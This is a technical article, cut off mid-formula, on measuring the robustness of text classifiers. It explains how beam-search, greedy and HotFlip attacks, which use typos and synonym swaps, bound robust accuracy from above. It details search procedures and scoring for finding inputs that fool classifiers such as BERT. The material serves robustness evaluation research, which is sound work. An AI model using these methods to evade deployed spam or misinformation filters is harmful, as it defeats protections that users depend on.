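# Beam-search attacks as upper bounds on the robust accuracy of text classifiers

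## What is robust accuracy, and why does an attack only bound it from above?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or messages into spam and legitimate mail. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples whose label it predicts correctly. This measures performance on text as people wrote it, but a classifier can do much worse when someone deliberately alters the text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a classifier that rated a film review negative when it contained the phrase "finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

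Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right under every alteration the evaluation allows. Researchers can rarely compute it, because even a four-word sentence may have hundreds of millions of allowed versions. Instead, they usually run an attack, which searches for one altered version that the classifier gets wrong. Many attacks use beam search, which changes the text step by step, keeps a fixed number of the most promising versions at each step, and extends only those. The classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because the search can miss versions that the classifier gets wrong.

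### Perturbations and the attack surface

A perturbation is a changed version of an input text that the evaluation allows, and the attack surface $B(x)$ is the set of all perturbations of the text $x$. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, a study of defences against typos, built this set word by word. A text $x$ consists of words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and each word $x_i$ has its own set $B(x_i)$ of allowed versions. A perturbation picks one version for every word, and each choice is independent of the others:

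$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

In the typo study, the attacker may insert, delete or substitute one letter in each word, or swap two adjacent characters, as long as the word's first and last characters stay in place. "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable", but not "th movie as miserable", because "th" has lost its last letter and "as" its first. $B(x_i)$ normally includes the unchanged word, so the attack surface includes the original text.

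Other evaluations set a perturbation budget, a cap on how many changes one text may contain, so whether a word can change depends on how many other changes have been made. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed a fixed number of characters per text to change, each to a character on a neighbouring key. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) listed the allowed transformations, with a maximum number of uses for each, such as deleting up to two stop words ("the", "is") and replacing up to two words with synonyms.

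A robust accuracy means little unless we know the surface, the set of perturbed texts allowed in the attack. The neighbouring-key rule with a budget of one character gives at most 206 perturbations for any sentence in the SST film reviews. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, also allowed one character edit on SST, but they included insertions, deletions and replacements by any character, and their largest surface contained 33,742 texts.

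### Four accuracies

Let $f$ be the classifier and $y$ the correct label of $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples $(x, y)$ from the task. Standard accuracy concerns the texts as written:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

Robust accuracy gives credit for an example only if the classifier is right on the whole attack surface. The minimum below is 1 when every perturbation receives the correct label, and a single error pulls it down to 0:

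$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E} \min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y]$$

Attack accuracy replaces the minimum with one text, $a(x)$, which the attack $a$ returns at the end of its search:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f; a) = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y]$$

Certified accuracy comes from methods that try to prove, for a given example, that no perturbation can produce an error. Let $c(x, y)$ be 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it does not:

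$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}}(f; c) = \mathbb{E}\; c(x, y)$$

Huang and colleagues explain the four kinds of accuracy using a single negative review, "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 perturbations with up to three neighbouring-key typos. Standard accuracy requires only one run of the classifier, on the original sentence. For attack accuracy, a heuristic search picks a typo version that looks especially harmful, and the classifier has to get that version right. Robust accuracy requires an exhaustive search through all 2,951 perturbations. Huang and colleagues call the result oracle accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues call it exhaustive accuracy. A certificate avoids the enumeration by calculating limits on the classifier's output for any of the perturbations.

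The last three figures always come in the same order:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}$$

Standard accuracy is normally the highest of the four, because attacks skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong and return the original text when they find no harmful edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all four on the same classifiers of news stories, allowing one character edit. In one of their settings, standard accuracy was 74.80%, attack accuracy 62.20%, robust accuracy 62.07% and certified accuracy 38.80%. These are averages over three trained models and 1,000 test texts, so the attack missed a harmful edit in about 4 of 3,000 cases.

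### Why the bound holds

Take one example $(x, y)$ and suppose that the attack returns a text inside $B(x)$. If the classifier mislabels $a(x)$, then at least one member of $B(x)$ receives a wrong label. The minimum over $B(x)$ is then 0, and the example counts as an error for robust accuracy too. If the classifier labels $a(x)$ correctly, nothing follows about the minimum. There may be no harmful perturbation, or there may be one that the search never tried. In both cases

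$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y]$$

Because the inequality holds for every example, it also holds for the average, so $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}$. The gap between the two is the share of examples that have a harmful perturbation the attack failed to find. Certified accuracy is instead a lower bound on robust accuracy, because it counts only examples for which a proof guarantees a minimum of 1, and examples without a proof may also be robust.

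The argument holds however the attack works, so it covers beam search, random guessing and even an attack that always returns the original text, for which attack accuracy equals standard accuracy. The bound remains valid even when the search is poor, though a better search tightens it. Anyone can check a success by running the classifier once on the text that the attack returned.

The four figures differ on an invented test set of ten sentences. Sentences 5 and 6 are real cases from Huang and colleagues, who attacked their classifiers with HotFlip, a method that uses the classifier's gradients to choose which characters to replace. HotFlip did not change the prediction on either sentence. Exhaustive search then found "you've sern them a million times", which the classifier labelled positive, and "choose tour reaction" for "choose your reaction", which changed a positive prediction to negative.

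| Sentences | Correct as written? | Does the attack find an error? | Does B(x) contain an error? | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes, the original itself | yes | no |
| 2, 3, 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |
| 8, 9, 10 | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Accuracy** | standard: 90% | attack: 60% | robust: 40% | certified: 30% |

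The classifier still labels six of the ten sentences correctly after the attack, but two of those six have a typo that would cause an error and that the attack missed. Someone who saw only the 60% accuracy under attack could conclude that robust accuracy is at most 60%, but not whether it is 60%, 40% or zero.

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of attack accuracy. The success rate is usually the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an error. Here the attack succeeds on three of the nine correctly classified texts, or 33%. Multiplying standard accuracy by the share of attacks that fail gives the attack accuracy: 90% × 2/3 = 60%.

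### When the bound is valid

The proof needs $a(x)$ to lie inside $B(x)$, and published attacks have not always met this condition. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared several search algorithms, including a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm method, which both make new texts by combining members of a population of altered texts. The original programs for these two methods did not check whether a combined text met the rules applied to every other altered text, so Yoo and colleagues added the check before running their comparison.

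A subtler version of the problem arises when the rules refer to the current text instead of the original. Jia and colleagues criticised an earlier synonym attack for this. It replaced words one at a time and looked up the permitted synonyms of the current wording, so one replacement could permit or forbid others, and the same word could change several times. Meaning drifts under such a rule. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours, and those to theirs, and found 19,122 words in one connected group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore defined the allowed substitutions relative to the original sentence and let each word change only once.

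An attack that returns texts outside the agreed surface can report an accuracy below the robust accuracy. Suppose that a programming error lets the attack on the ten sentences alter first letters, which the rules forbid, and that it fools the classifier on sentences 2 to 8. It reports an attack accuracy of 20%, although robust accuracy on the agreed surface is still 40%. The errors on sentences 7 and 8 are real errors of the classifier, but they occur on texts that the evaluation does not allow. The certificates reveal the fault in this case because sentence 8 has a proof that no text in $B(x)$ causes an error, so the text that fooled the classifier there must lie outside $B(x)$. Any attack accuracy below a certified accuracy for the same examples and surface is a sign that one of the two programs is wrong. The attack can be fixed by testing whether each returned text belongs to $B(x)$ and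 counting the attack as failed if it does not.

The change must also preserve the correct label. The formulas for robust and attack accuracy compare the prediction on an altered text with $y$, the label of the original, so they assume that the label still applies. Yoo and colleagues state this assumption for their own scoring. Typos that leave the outer letters alone rarely violate it, but synonym attacks often do. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a case in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative review into a positive one. A classifier that changes its answer there is right, but the formula counts an error. Human raters in the same study judged 5,581 attacked texts, with five raters per text, and found that the original label still applied in 61.1% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the attack.

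*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) is far harsher, estimating that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are invalid. Its standard is stricter because it requires every replacement to preserve meaning. It calculates the chance of this by multiplying probabilities based on human ratings of individual word pairs, as if the replacements were independent. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative, so whether the label survives is the more relevant test for robust accuracy. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines validity by that test. Its participants label both original and attacked texts, because people misread unaltered reviews too, and only a drop in how often they choose the correct label points to invalid perturbations.

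When some texts in $B(x)$ change the correct label, accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy over $B(x)$ as defined. But the evaluator wanted robust accuracy over only the texts that preserve the label. An attack that succeeds with label-changing texts has gone outside that subset, so the reported accuracy may be lower than the robust accuracy the evaluator wanted, as with the attack that altered first letters.

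### Searching less and allowing less

Attacks seldom test every perturbation of a text. The search may skip some to save time, and the evaluator may have ruled that others are not valid perturbations.

Suppose first that the search confines itself to a smaller set $C(x)$ inside $B(x)$. A minimum over fewer texts can only stay the same or rise, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \text{ on } B \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} \text{ on } C \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}} \text{ within } C$$

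The attack accuracy remains a valid upper bound for the full surface, but a looser one, because the attack cannot find harmful texts outside $C(x)$. When Jones and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers, their beam search tried only a small candidate set $B'(x_i)$ from $B(x_i)$ for each word, and they reported the result as an upper bound on robust accuracy against all the typos in $B(x)$.

Now suppose the evaluator declares the texts outside $C(x)$ inadmissible. The attack may run the same computation and produce the same number, but that number now bounds robust accuracy on $C$, which may be much higher than robust accuracy on $B$ because errors on the excluded texts no longer count.

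Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show how much such a ruling can matter. They started from TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, and found that many of its outputs did not preserve meaning. One turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They kept the search procedure and tightened the rules. Replacement words had to be closer to the originals on a numerical measure of similarity, whole sentences had to pass a similar test, and a grammar checker rejected outputs with new mistakes. Against BERT, a language model they had trained to classify IMDB film reviews, the attack's success rate dropped from 85.0% to 13.9%. It rose to 87.1% when they removed only the rule on word similarity.

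The classifier was no more robust at 13.9% than at 85.0%. Morris and colleagues had good reason to adopt a stricter surface, since the old one contained many texts on which errors should not count against a classifier, but the two rates measure different quantities. The high attack accuracy under the strict rules is a valid but weak upper bound on robust accuracy over the looser surface, but the low attack accuracy under the loose rules does not bound robust accuracy over the strict surface, because the texts that fooled the classifier may be inadmissible there. Readers can tell a restricted search from a redefined surface only if the paper defines $B(x)$ separately from what the attack tried.

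### Several attacks and a finite test set

An evaluator who has run several attacks can merge them into one tighter bound. An example counts as robust only if all of the attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$ fail on it:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{comb}} = \mathbb{E} \min_{j} \mathbf{1}[f(a_j(x)) = y]$$

This amounts to a single attack that returns the first harmful text any of its parts finds, so the earlier proof applies unchanged as long as every part stays inside the same $B(x)$. The combined accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack. Suppose a second attack on the ten sentences finds errors in 2, 3 and 5 but misses 4, and sentence 1 is wrong from the start. Its attack accuracy is 60%, the same as the first attack's, so comparing the two averages would not show that the attacks break different sentences. Together they break sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives a combined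 accuracy of 50%, closer to the true 40%.

Combining attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy more when they succeed on different examples. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with one fixed set of allowed synonyms. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 62.1% of the reviews, beam search with a width of eight on 67.3%, and particle swarm search on 74.9%. If the two weaker methods broke some reviews that particle swarm search missed, the three together would succeed on more than 74.9%, but checking this requires the results for each review. Repeating a randomized search can help in the same way, since each run is in effect another attack.

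A finite test set adds a separate source of error. The formulas average over all the examples a task might produce, while an experiment averages over only $n$ of them. The ordering of the accuracies is exact on the same $n$ examples but may not hold between figures from different samples, and each figure only estimates the accuracy on the whole task. Jia and colleagues tested one of their classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB reviews and found an attack accuracy of 75.0% and a certified accuracy of 74.2%. The classifier was therefore robust on at least 742 and at most 750 of those reviews. For IMDB reviews in general, the usual 95% margin on a share of 75% from 1,000 examples is about 2.7 percentage points either way, more than three times the distance between the two bounds. The margin is much wider for small samples. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to limit their exhaustive search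 on long fake-news articles to 50 texts, where a single article changes a model's score by two points and the margin around a score of 92% is roughly 7.5 points.

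## Why can't every perturbation be tested?

Exhaustive search can stop at the first error, but to show that an example is robust, it has to run the classifier on every text in $B(x)$. For most attack surfaces, $B(x)$ contains far too many texts to do this.

### Counting the typos in one word

Under the typo rules of Jones and colleagues, each word may contain at most one typo, which must leave its first and last letters unchanged. For a word of $n$ lowercase letters, with $n$ at least 3 and no two adjacent letters equal, the count must be of distinct results rather than edits, because two edits can produce the same string.

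- **Insertions.** A new letter can go into any of the $n-1$ gaps between letters, and there are 26 letters to choose from, which makes $26(n-1)$ insertions. But a copy of an inner letter gives the same result whether it goes before or after the original: both ways of doubling the "h" in "the" give "thhe". This happens once for each of the $n-2$ inner letters, so the number of different results is $26(n-1)-(n-2) = 25n-24$.
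- **Deletions.** Any of the $n-2$ inner letters can go.
- **Substitutions.** Each inner letter can become any of 25 others, which gives $25(n-2) = 25n-50$.
- **Swaps.** The inner letters form $n-3$ adjacent pairs.
- **No change.** The word itself adds 1.

These groups do not overlap. Insertions make the word longer and deletions make it shorter, while a substitution changes one position and a swap changes two. The total is therefore

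$$|B(x_i)| = (25n-24) + (n-2) + (25n-50) + (n-3) + 1 = 52n - 78$$

| | Formula | "the" | "movie" | "miserable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | $25n-24$ | 51 | 101 | 201 |
| Deletions | $n-2$ | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Substitutions | $25n-50$ | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Swaps | $n-3$ | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| No change | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | $52n-78$ | **78** | **182** | **390** |

Words outside these conditions differ only slightly. "Good" has 128 versions instead of 130, because deleting either "o" gives "god" and swapping the two changes nothing. A two-letter word has 27 versions, made up of 26 insertions and the word itself.

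### From one word to a whole text

Each word can change independently of the others, so the counts multiply. "The movie was miserable" has words of 3, 5, 3 and 9 letters:

$$78 \times 182 \times 78 \times 390 = 431{,}842{,}320$$

Jones and colleagues give exactly this number for the sentence. A classifier that handled 1,000 texts per second would need five days to process all the perturbed versions. Adding one more five-letter word would multiply the work by 182, increasing the time to about two and a half years.

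For SST-2, the version of the SST film reviews with only positive and negative labels, Jones and colleagues report an average of $10^{97}$ perturbations per example. A text of 43 five-letter words has about that many, since $182^{43}$ is about $10^{97}$. The average poorly represents the typical review because the longest texts dominate it. In a set of 1,821 reviews, the size of SST's test set, a single review of 45 five-letter words would lift the average above $10^{97}$ even if every other review had only one version.

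Synonym attacks grow in the same way. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, there are $T+1$ options per word, including leaving it alone. Yoo and colleagues therefore count

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

changed texts, where the subtraction removes the original. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Doubling the number of synonyms to 16 raises this to about $4 \times 10^{24}$, but doubling the length to 40 words raises it to about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$. Length matters more because it is the exponent, while the number of choices per word is only the base.

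In practice, many words have few acceptable synonyms or none, but long texts still have a vast number of perturbations. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight replacements per word and discarded those that a language model found implausible in context. The IMDB film reviews still had a median of $10^{31}$ perturbations and a maximum of $10^{271}$. The median is much more informative than the average here, because a single review with $10^{271}$ perturbations would raise the average of a million reviews to at least $10^{265}$.

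### Capping the number of changes

A perturbation budget slows this growth dramatically. Suppose a text has $m$ positions that can change, each with $t$ alternatives, and the attacker may change at most $k$ of them. For each number of changes $j$ up to $k$, the attacker chooses $j$ positions and then one alternative for each:

$$|B(x)| = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} t^j$$

If $k$ equals $m$, the sum is $(t+1)^m$, because each of the $m$ words can either stay as it is or be replaced by one of $t$ synonyms. If $k$ is small, the sum grows roughly like $(mt)^k/k!$, so the text's length is no longer in the exponent. Doubling the length then multiplies the count by about four under a budget of two and about eight under a budget of three.

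This formula exactly fits the character changes used by Huang and colleagues, who gave each character one alternative, a neighbouring key, so $t = 1$. Their example "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so allowing up to three typos gives $26 + 325 + 2{,}600 = 2{,}951$ changed versions. Across the SST test set, the largest sets of possible texts contained 206, 21,116 and 1,436,026 texts for budgets of one, two and three characters. The formula gives the same three numbers for a text with 205 changeable characters. Without a budget, that text would have $2^{205}$ versions, or about $5 \times 10^{61}$.

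Limiting how many words an attacker can misspell also reduces the number of possible versions of a text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, studied attackers who could misspell one or two words per sentence. By the count above, a two-word limit cuts "the movie was miserable" from 431,842,320 versions to 164,843. Jones and colleagues report an average for SST-2 of 5 million versions with a two-word limit and $10^{97}$ without it. A text of five-letter words would need 18 words to have about 5 million versions under the limit, and 43 words to have $10^{97}$ without it. The average under the limit is thus much closer to the count for an ordinary review, because long texts no longer dominate it.

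The number of choices at each position still matters. On AG News, a set of short news stories, one neighbouring-key typo gives at most 722 texts, while allowing any one-character edit, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did, gives up to 85,686. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains where such numbers come from. A text of $m$ characters has $2m+1$ places to edit, counting the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. With an alphabet of $q$ characters, one edit can produce at most $(q+1)(2m+1)$ texts. Each further edit multiplies the count by about this much, so the count grows exponentially with the number of edits allowed.

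### Where exhaustive search stops

The table compares the surfaces and shows how far each study took exhaustive search on them. All sizes are for a single text.

| Study | Texts | Allowed changes | Number of texts in B(x) | Exhaustive search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | SST | 1, 2 or 3 synonyms | at most 49; 674; 5,136 | yes, up to 5 changes |
| Huang and colleagues | SST | 1, 2 or 3 neighbouring keys | at most 206; 21,116; 1,436,026 | yes, up to 3 changes |
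| Huang and colleagues | AG News | 1 or 2 neighbouring keys | at most 722; 260,282 | yes, up to 2 changes |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | SST; AG News | any 1 character edit | at most 33,742; 85,686 | yes, for 1 edit only |
| Zhang and colleagues | SST-2, 56 words and punctuation marks | 4 stop words deleted, 2 synonyms | at most 68,002 | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | AG News, first 30 characters | 4 deletions, 2 neighbouring keys | 7,499,469 | no |
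| Zhang and colleagues | AG News, all 300 characters | 4 deletions, 1 neighbouring key | 20,252,321,116 | no |
| Jia and colleagues | IMDB | synonyms for every word | median $10^{31}$ | no |
| Jones and colleagues | SST-2 | one typo in every word | average $10^{97}$ | no |

In these studies, exhaustive testing was practical only up to a few million texts per example. Huang and colleagues handled 1,436,026 texts for their largest SST case but could not handle a budget of four changes, for which the formula gives about 73 million. On AG News they stopped at two changes; allowing a third would have meant about 62 million texts. Zhang and colleagues considered 7.5 million infeasible. Word-level perturbations stay below the limit at larger budgets because a sentence has fewer words than characters, and few of those words have synonyms.

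Testing every perturbation quickly becomes too slow as texts get longer or more edits are allowed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every one-edit version of each text on a modern graphics processor, using small networks with a single convolutional layer. This took 2 to 4 seconds per text on SST, 15 to 29 seconds on AG News, about 2 to 4 minutes on IMDB and 16 to 20 minutes on long fake-news articles. With two edits, they ran out of time on all four datasets. A second edit can follow any first edit, and the order usually makes no difference, so the number of two-edit versions is about half the square of the number of one-edit versions. For the SST text with the most one-edit versions, the number would grow from 33,742 to roughly 570 million.

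Faster hardware would raise the limit only slightly. With a classifier that ran a thousand times faster, Huang and colleagues could have raised the SST budget from three characters to four, but a budget of five would have required about 2.9 billion runs for the largest case. Without a budget, the same speed-up would allow exhaustive testing of the typo attack on just one extra five-letter word.

Researchers who want exact values therefore shrink the problem. In their main character-level experiments on AG News, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change only the first 30 or 35 characters of each story, making up to two edits of each of two kinds. On SST-2, they let the attacker change any part of the text but allowed only one edit of each kind. Shortening the text helps so much because the number of possible perturbations grows roughly as the text's length raised to the power of the number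 of edits. There are 27,405 ways to choose four characters to delete from 30, but about 331 million ways to choose four from 300.

Both measures give an exact robust accuracy for the smaller surface, but only an upper bound for the full one.

### Why no general shortcut exists

For some simple classifiers, an evaluator can quickly calculate the most harmful combination of changes without testing them all. If a classifier only adds up a separate score for each word, the evaluator can pick the worst replacement for each word separately. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word then requires 180 word scores instead of $10^{19}$ runs. Neural networks do not generally work like this, because the effect of one change depends on the others. Two replacements that are harmless individually may cause an error together.

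In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the best combination within a budget is NP-hard in general, even for some classifiers with a convex output function, a shape that usually makes optimization easier. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Such a method would also provide a polynomial-time way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The result concerns the worst case, so particular classifiers may still allow shortcuts, but an evaluator cannot count on finding one for an arbitrary network.

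When testing every perturbation would take too long, an attack can test only some of them. Pruthi and colleagues used both exhaustive and partial search in one study. For attacks with one typo, they tried every allowed edit until the prediction changed. For attacks with two, they kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tried every allowed edit to the remaining words. If a sentence has 1,000 possible single edits, this takes at most about 2,000 runs of the classifier, while testing all pairs could take about 500,000. But the partial search can miss the most harmful pair, which may not contain the most harmful single edit, so Pruthi and colleagues describe their two-typo result as an upper bound on the true robustness.

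## How does a beam-search attack work?

Beam search works like the two-typo attack of Pruthi and colleagues, but keeps several texts after each step instead of one. *Rectangle Search* (2023), a study of search algorithms, defines it as an incomplete and suboptimal variant of breadth-first search. Breadth-first search would test every text with one change, then every text with two, and so on until it had covered the whole attack surface. Beam search also adds one change at a time, but only to the $b$ most promising texts from the previous step, where $b$ is the beam width.

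### The steps

To decide which texts are promising, the attack needs a score. Yoo and colleagues use one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$:

$$s(\tilde{x}) = 1 - P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

A confident correct prediction has a score near 0. If there are only two labels, the classifier makes an error when the score passes 0.5. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
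2. Expand each text in the beam by making every allowed version with one more change.
3. Run the classifier on each new text and calculate its score.
4. If the classifier gets one of these texts wrong, stop and return that text.
5. Otherwise, rank the new texts by score, keep the best $b$ and discard the rest.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no word is left to change or the perturbation budget runs out. The attack has then failed, and the example counts as correct.

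In this example, the positive review is "truly moving film", and each word has one allowed typo: "trly", "movng" and "flim". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| truly moving film | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| trly moving film | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| truly movng film | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| truly moving flim | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| trly movng film | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| truly movng flim | 0.58 | 0.42 |
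| trly moving flim | 0.35 | **0.65** |
| trly movng flim | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With a beam width of 2, the first round tests the three texts with one typo. None of them causes an error, so the search keeps "truly movng film" (0.40) and "truly moving flim" (0.30) and drops "trly moving film" (0.20). The second round adds one more typo to each text in the beam. "Truly movng film" leads to "trly movng film" (0.45) and "truly movng flim" (0.42). "Truly moving flim" leads to "truly movng flim" again and to "trly moving flim" (0.65). The classifier labels this last text negative, so the attack stops.

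With only seven changed texts, exhaustive search would have taken no more work than beam search, which saves work only on larger attack surfaces. The example also shows that two routes can lead to the same text. Unless the program removes duplicates, one text can take up two places in the beam, which then holds fewer distinct texts than its width allows. The beam-search code in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, does not remove duplicates.

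The stopping rule needs care when there are more than two labels. Suppose a news story belongs under "sports", and two altered versions give these probabilities:

| Version | Sports | Business | World | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | sports (correct) |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | business (error) |

Version A has the higher score, but only version B fools the classifier. TextAttack's beam search checks only the top-scoring text for success, as does the pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues. Both would therefore keep searching after generating version B, and might end without finding another text that fools the classifier. One remedy is to check every text the classifier has scored, and another is to change the score. Charmer, a 2024 character-level attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, subtracts the classifier's output for the correct label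 from its highest output for any wrong label. This gives −0.15 for version A and 0.02 for version B, so version B now ranks first.

### Fixed order or every position

In the example, each round considered typos in every word that was still unchanged. Yoo and colleagues use this form and let each word change only once. If a text has $W$ words with $T$ options each, a text in the beam at round $r$ has $W-r+1$ unchanged words. That round therefore needs up to $b(W-r+1)T$ queries, and if the attack never succeeds, the total over all rounds is at most

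$$bT\,(W + (W-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{bTW(W+1)}{2}$$

This is of order $b \times W^2 \times T$, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. If the perturbation budget allows $k$ changes, the search ends after $k$ rounds, which reduces the computation to at most $b \times k \times W \times T$.

A faster form visits the words in a fixed order. At each word, it tries every option for that word in every text in the beam and keeps the best $b$ results. Because it visits each word only once, it tries at most $b \times W \times T$ texts, a number that grows linearly with the length of the input. Jones and colleagues changed one word at a time in this way, with a beam width of five.

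The fixed-order form must have an option to leave a word unchanged, or it would change every word it reached. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) ranks the previous beam together with the new texts, so a text can stay in the beam unchanged. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) adds "keep the word" and "delete the word" to the options at each step. Its search also continues after the first success until it has several successful texts, then picks the one closest in meaning to the original. The first success is enough to compute an upper bound on robust accuracy.

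### Greedy search and word ranking

With a beam width of 1, beam search becomes greedy search, which takes the best single change at each step and never reconsiders it. In the example above, greedy search keeps only "truly movng film". It then moves to "trly movng film" (0.45) and "trly movng flim" (0.48), both of which the classifier still labels positive. It never tests "trly moving flim", the only version that changes the label, because it has already kept the typo "movng".

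Greedy search needs far fewer queries if it first ranks the words by importance and then changes them in that order. A word's importance is often measured by deleting it and seeing how much the score changes, which takes one query per word. The search then goes down the list, choosing the most harmful option for each word. The total is $W + WT$ queries, of order $W \times T$.

The table shows the maximum number of queries each search can need for a text with eight options per word. These counts exclude the run on the original text and include duplicates.

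| Search | Beam width | Order of cost | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by importance | 1 | $W \times T$ | 180 | 360 |
| Beam search, fixed word order | 8 | $b \times W \times T$ | 1,224 | 2,504 |
| Greedy, every position | 1 | $W^2 \times T$ | 1,680 | 6,560 |
| Beam search, every position | 8 | $b \times W^2 \times T$ | 12,320 | 50,240 |

Yoo and colleagues measured a similar spread when they attacked BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. On Yelp reviews, a successful attack took an average of 238 queries for greedy search over words ranked by deletion, 1,480 for ordinary greedy search and 9,674 for beam search with a width of eight. On much shorter film reviews, the same searches took 40, 69 and 303 queries. These averages leave out failed attacks, which usually take more queries because they run until no words are left. An evaluator has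 to run those queries too, and attacks fail more often against a robust classifier.

Ranking the words can take many queries. Fazla and colleagues tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence by fitting a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of the text. They cut the number of copies from 5,000 to 500 to save queries, but for a 20-word text this still takes 25 times as many queries as deleting each word once.

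A ranking can also direct the search to the wrong words. Deleting a word shows how much the prediction depends on it, but the allowed replacements for that word may all be harmless. The ranking may also go out of date, since one change can make other words more or less important. Charmer therefore ranks the positions again after each change. It puts a test character, normally a space, at each position in turn, picks the positions where this does the most damage, and tries every character there.

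Zhu and colleagues visit the words in order of importance but keep a beam of ten texts instead of one. On short film reviews, this took an average of 650 queries, compared with 114 for TextFooler, which searches greedily over ranked words.

### HotFlip: using gradients to choose the changes

All these searches score each candidate by running the classifier on it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of a change from the classifier's gradients. This requires access to the classifier's internals, whereas the searches above need only its output probabilities.

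HotFlip represents each character as a list of numbers with one slot for every character in the alphabet. The slot for the actual character holds a 1 and all the others hold 0. Replacing character $u$ with character $v$ at position $j$ means lowering slot $u$ from 1 to 0 and raising slot $v$ from 0 to 1. Let $J$ be the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each slot, so the estimated effect of the replacement is

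$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j^{(v)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j^{(u)}}$$

If the slope is 0.5 for the new character and −0.2 for the old one, the estimated rise in loss is 0.7. One forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, provide the slopes for every slot. HotFlip can then rank all possible replacements in the text without running the classifier on any of them. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of replacements, because all the later characters in the word shift by one place. It scales the estimate down according to the number of replacements, so that longer series do not rank higher merely because of their length.

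Beam search combines the individual changes. HotFlip applies the most promising replacements, computes new gradients for each text in the beam, and adds the next estimate to the running total. If $x_i$ is the text after $i$ changes, so that $x_0$ is the original, a sequence of $k$ changes $c_1, \dots, c_k$ has the score

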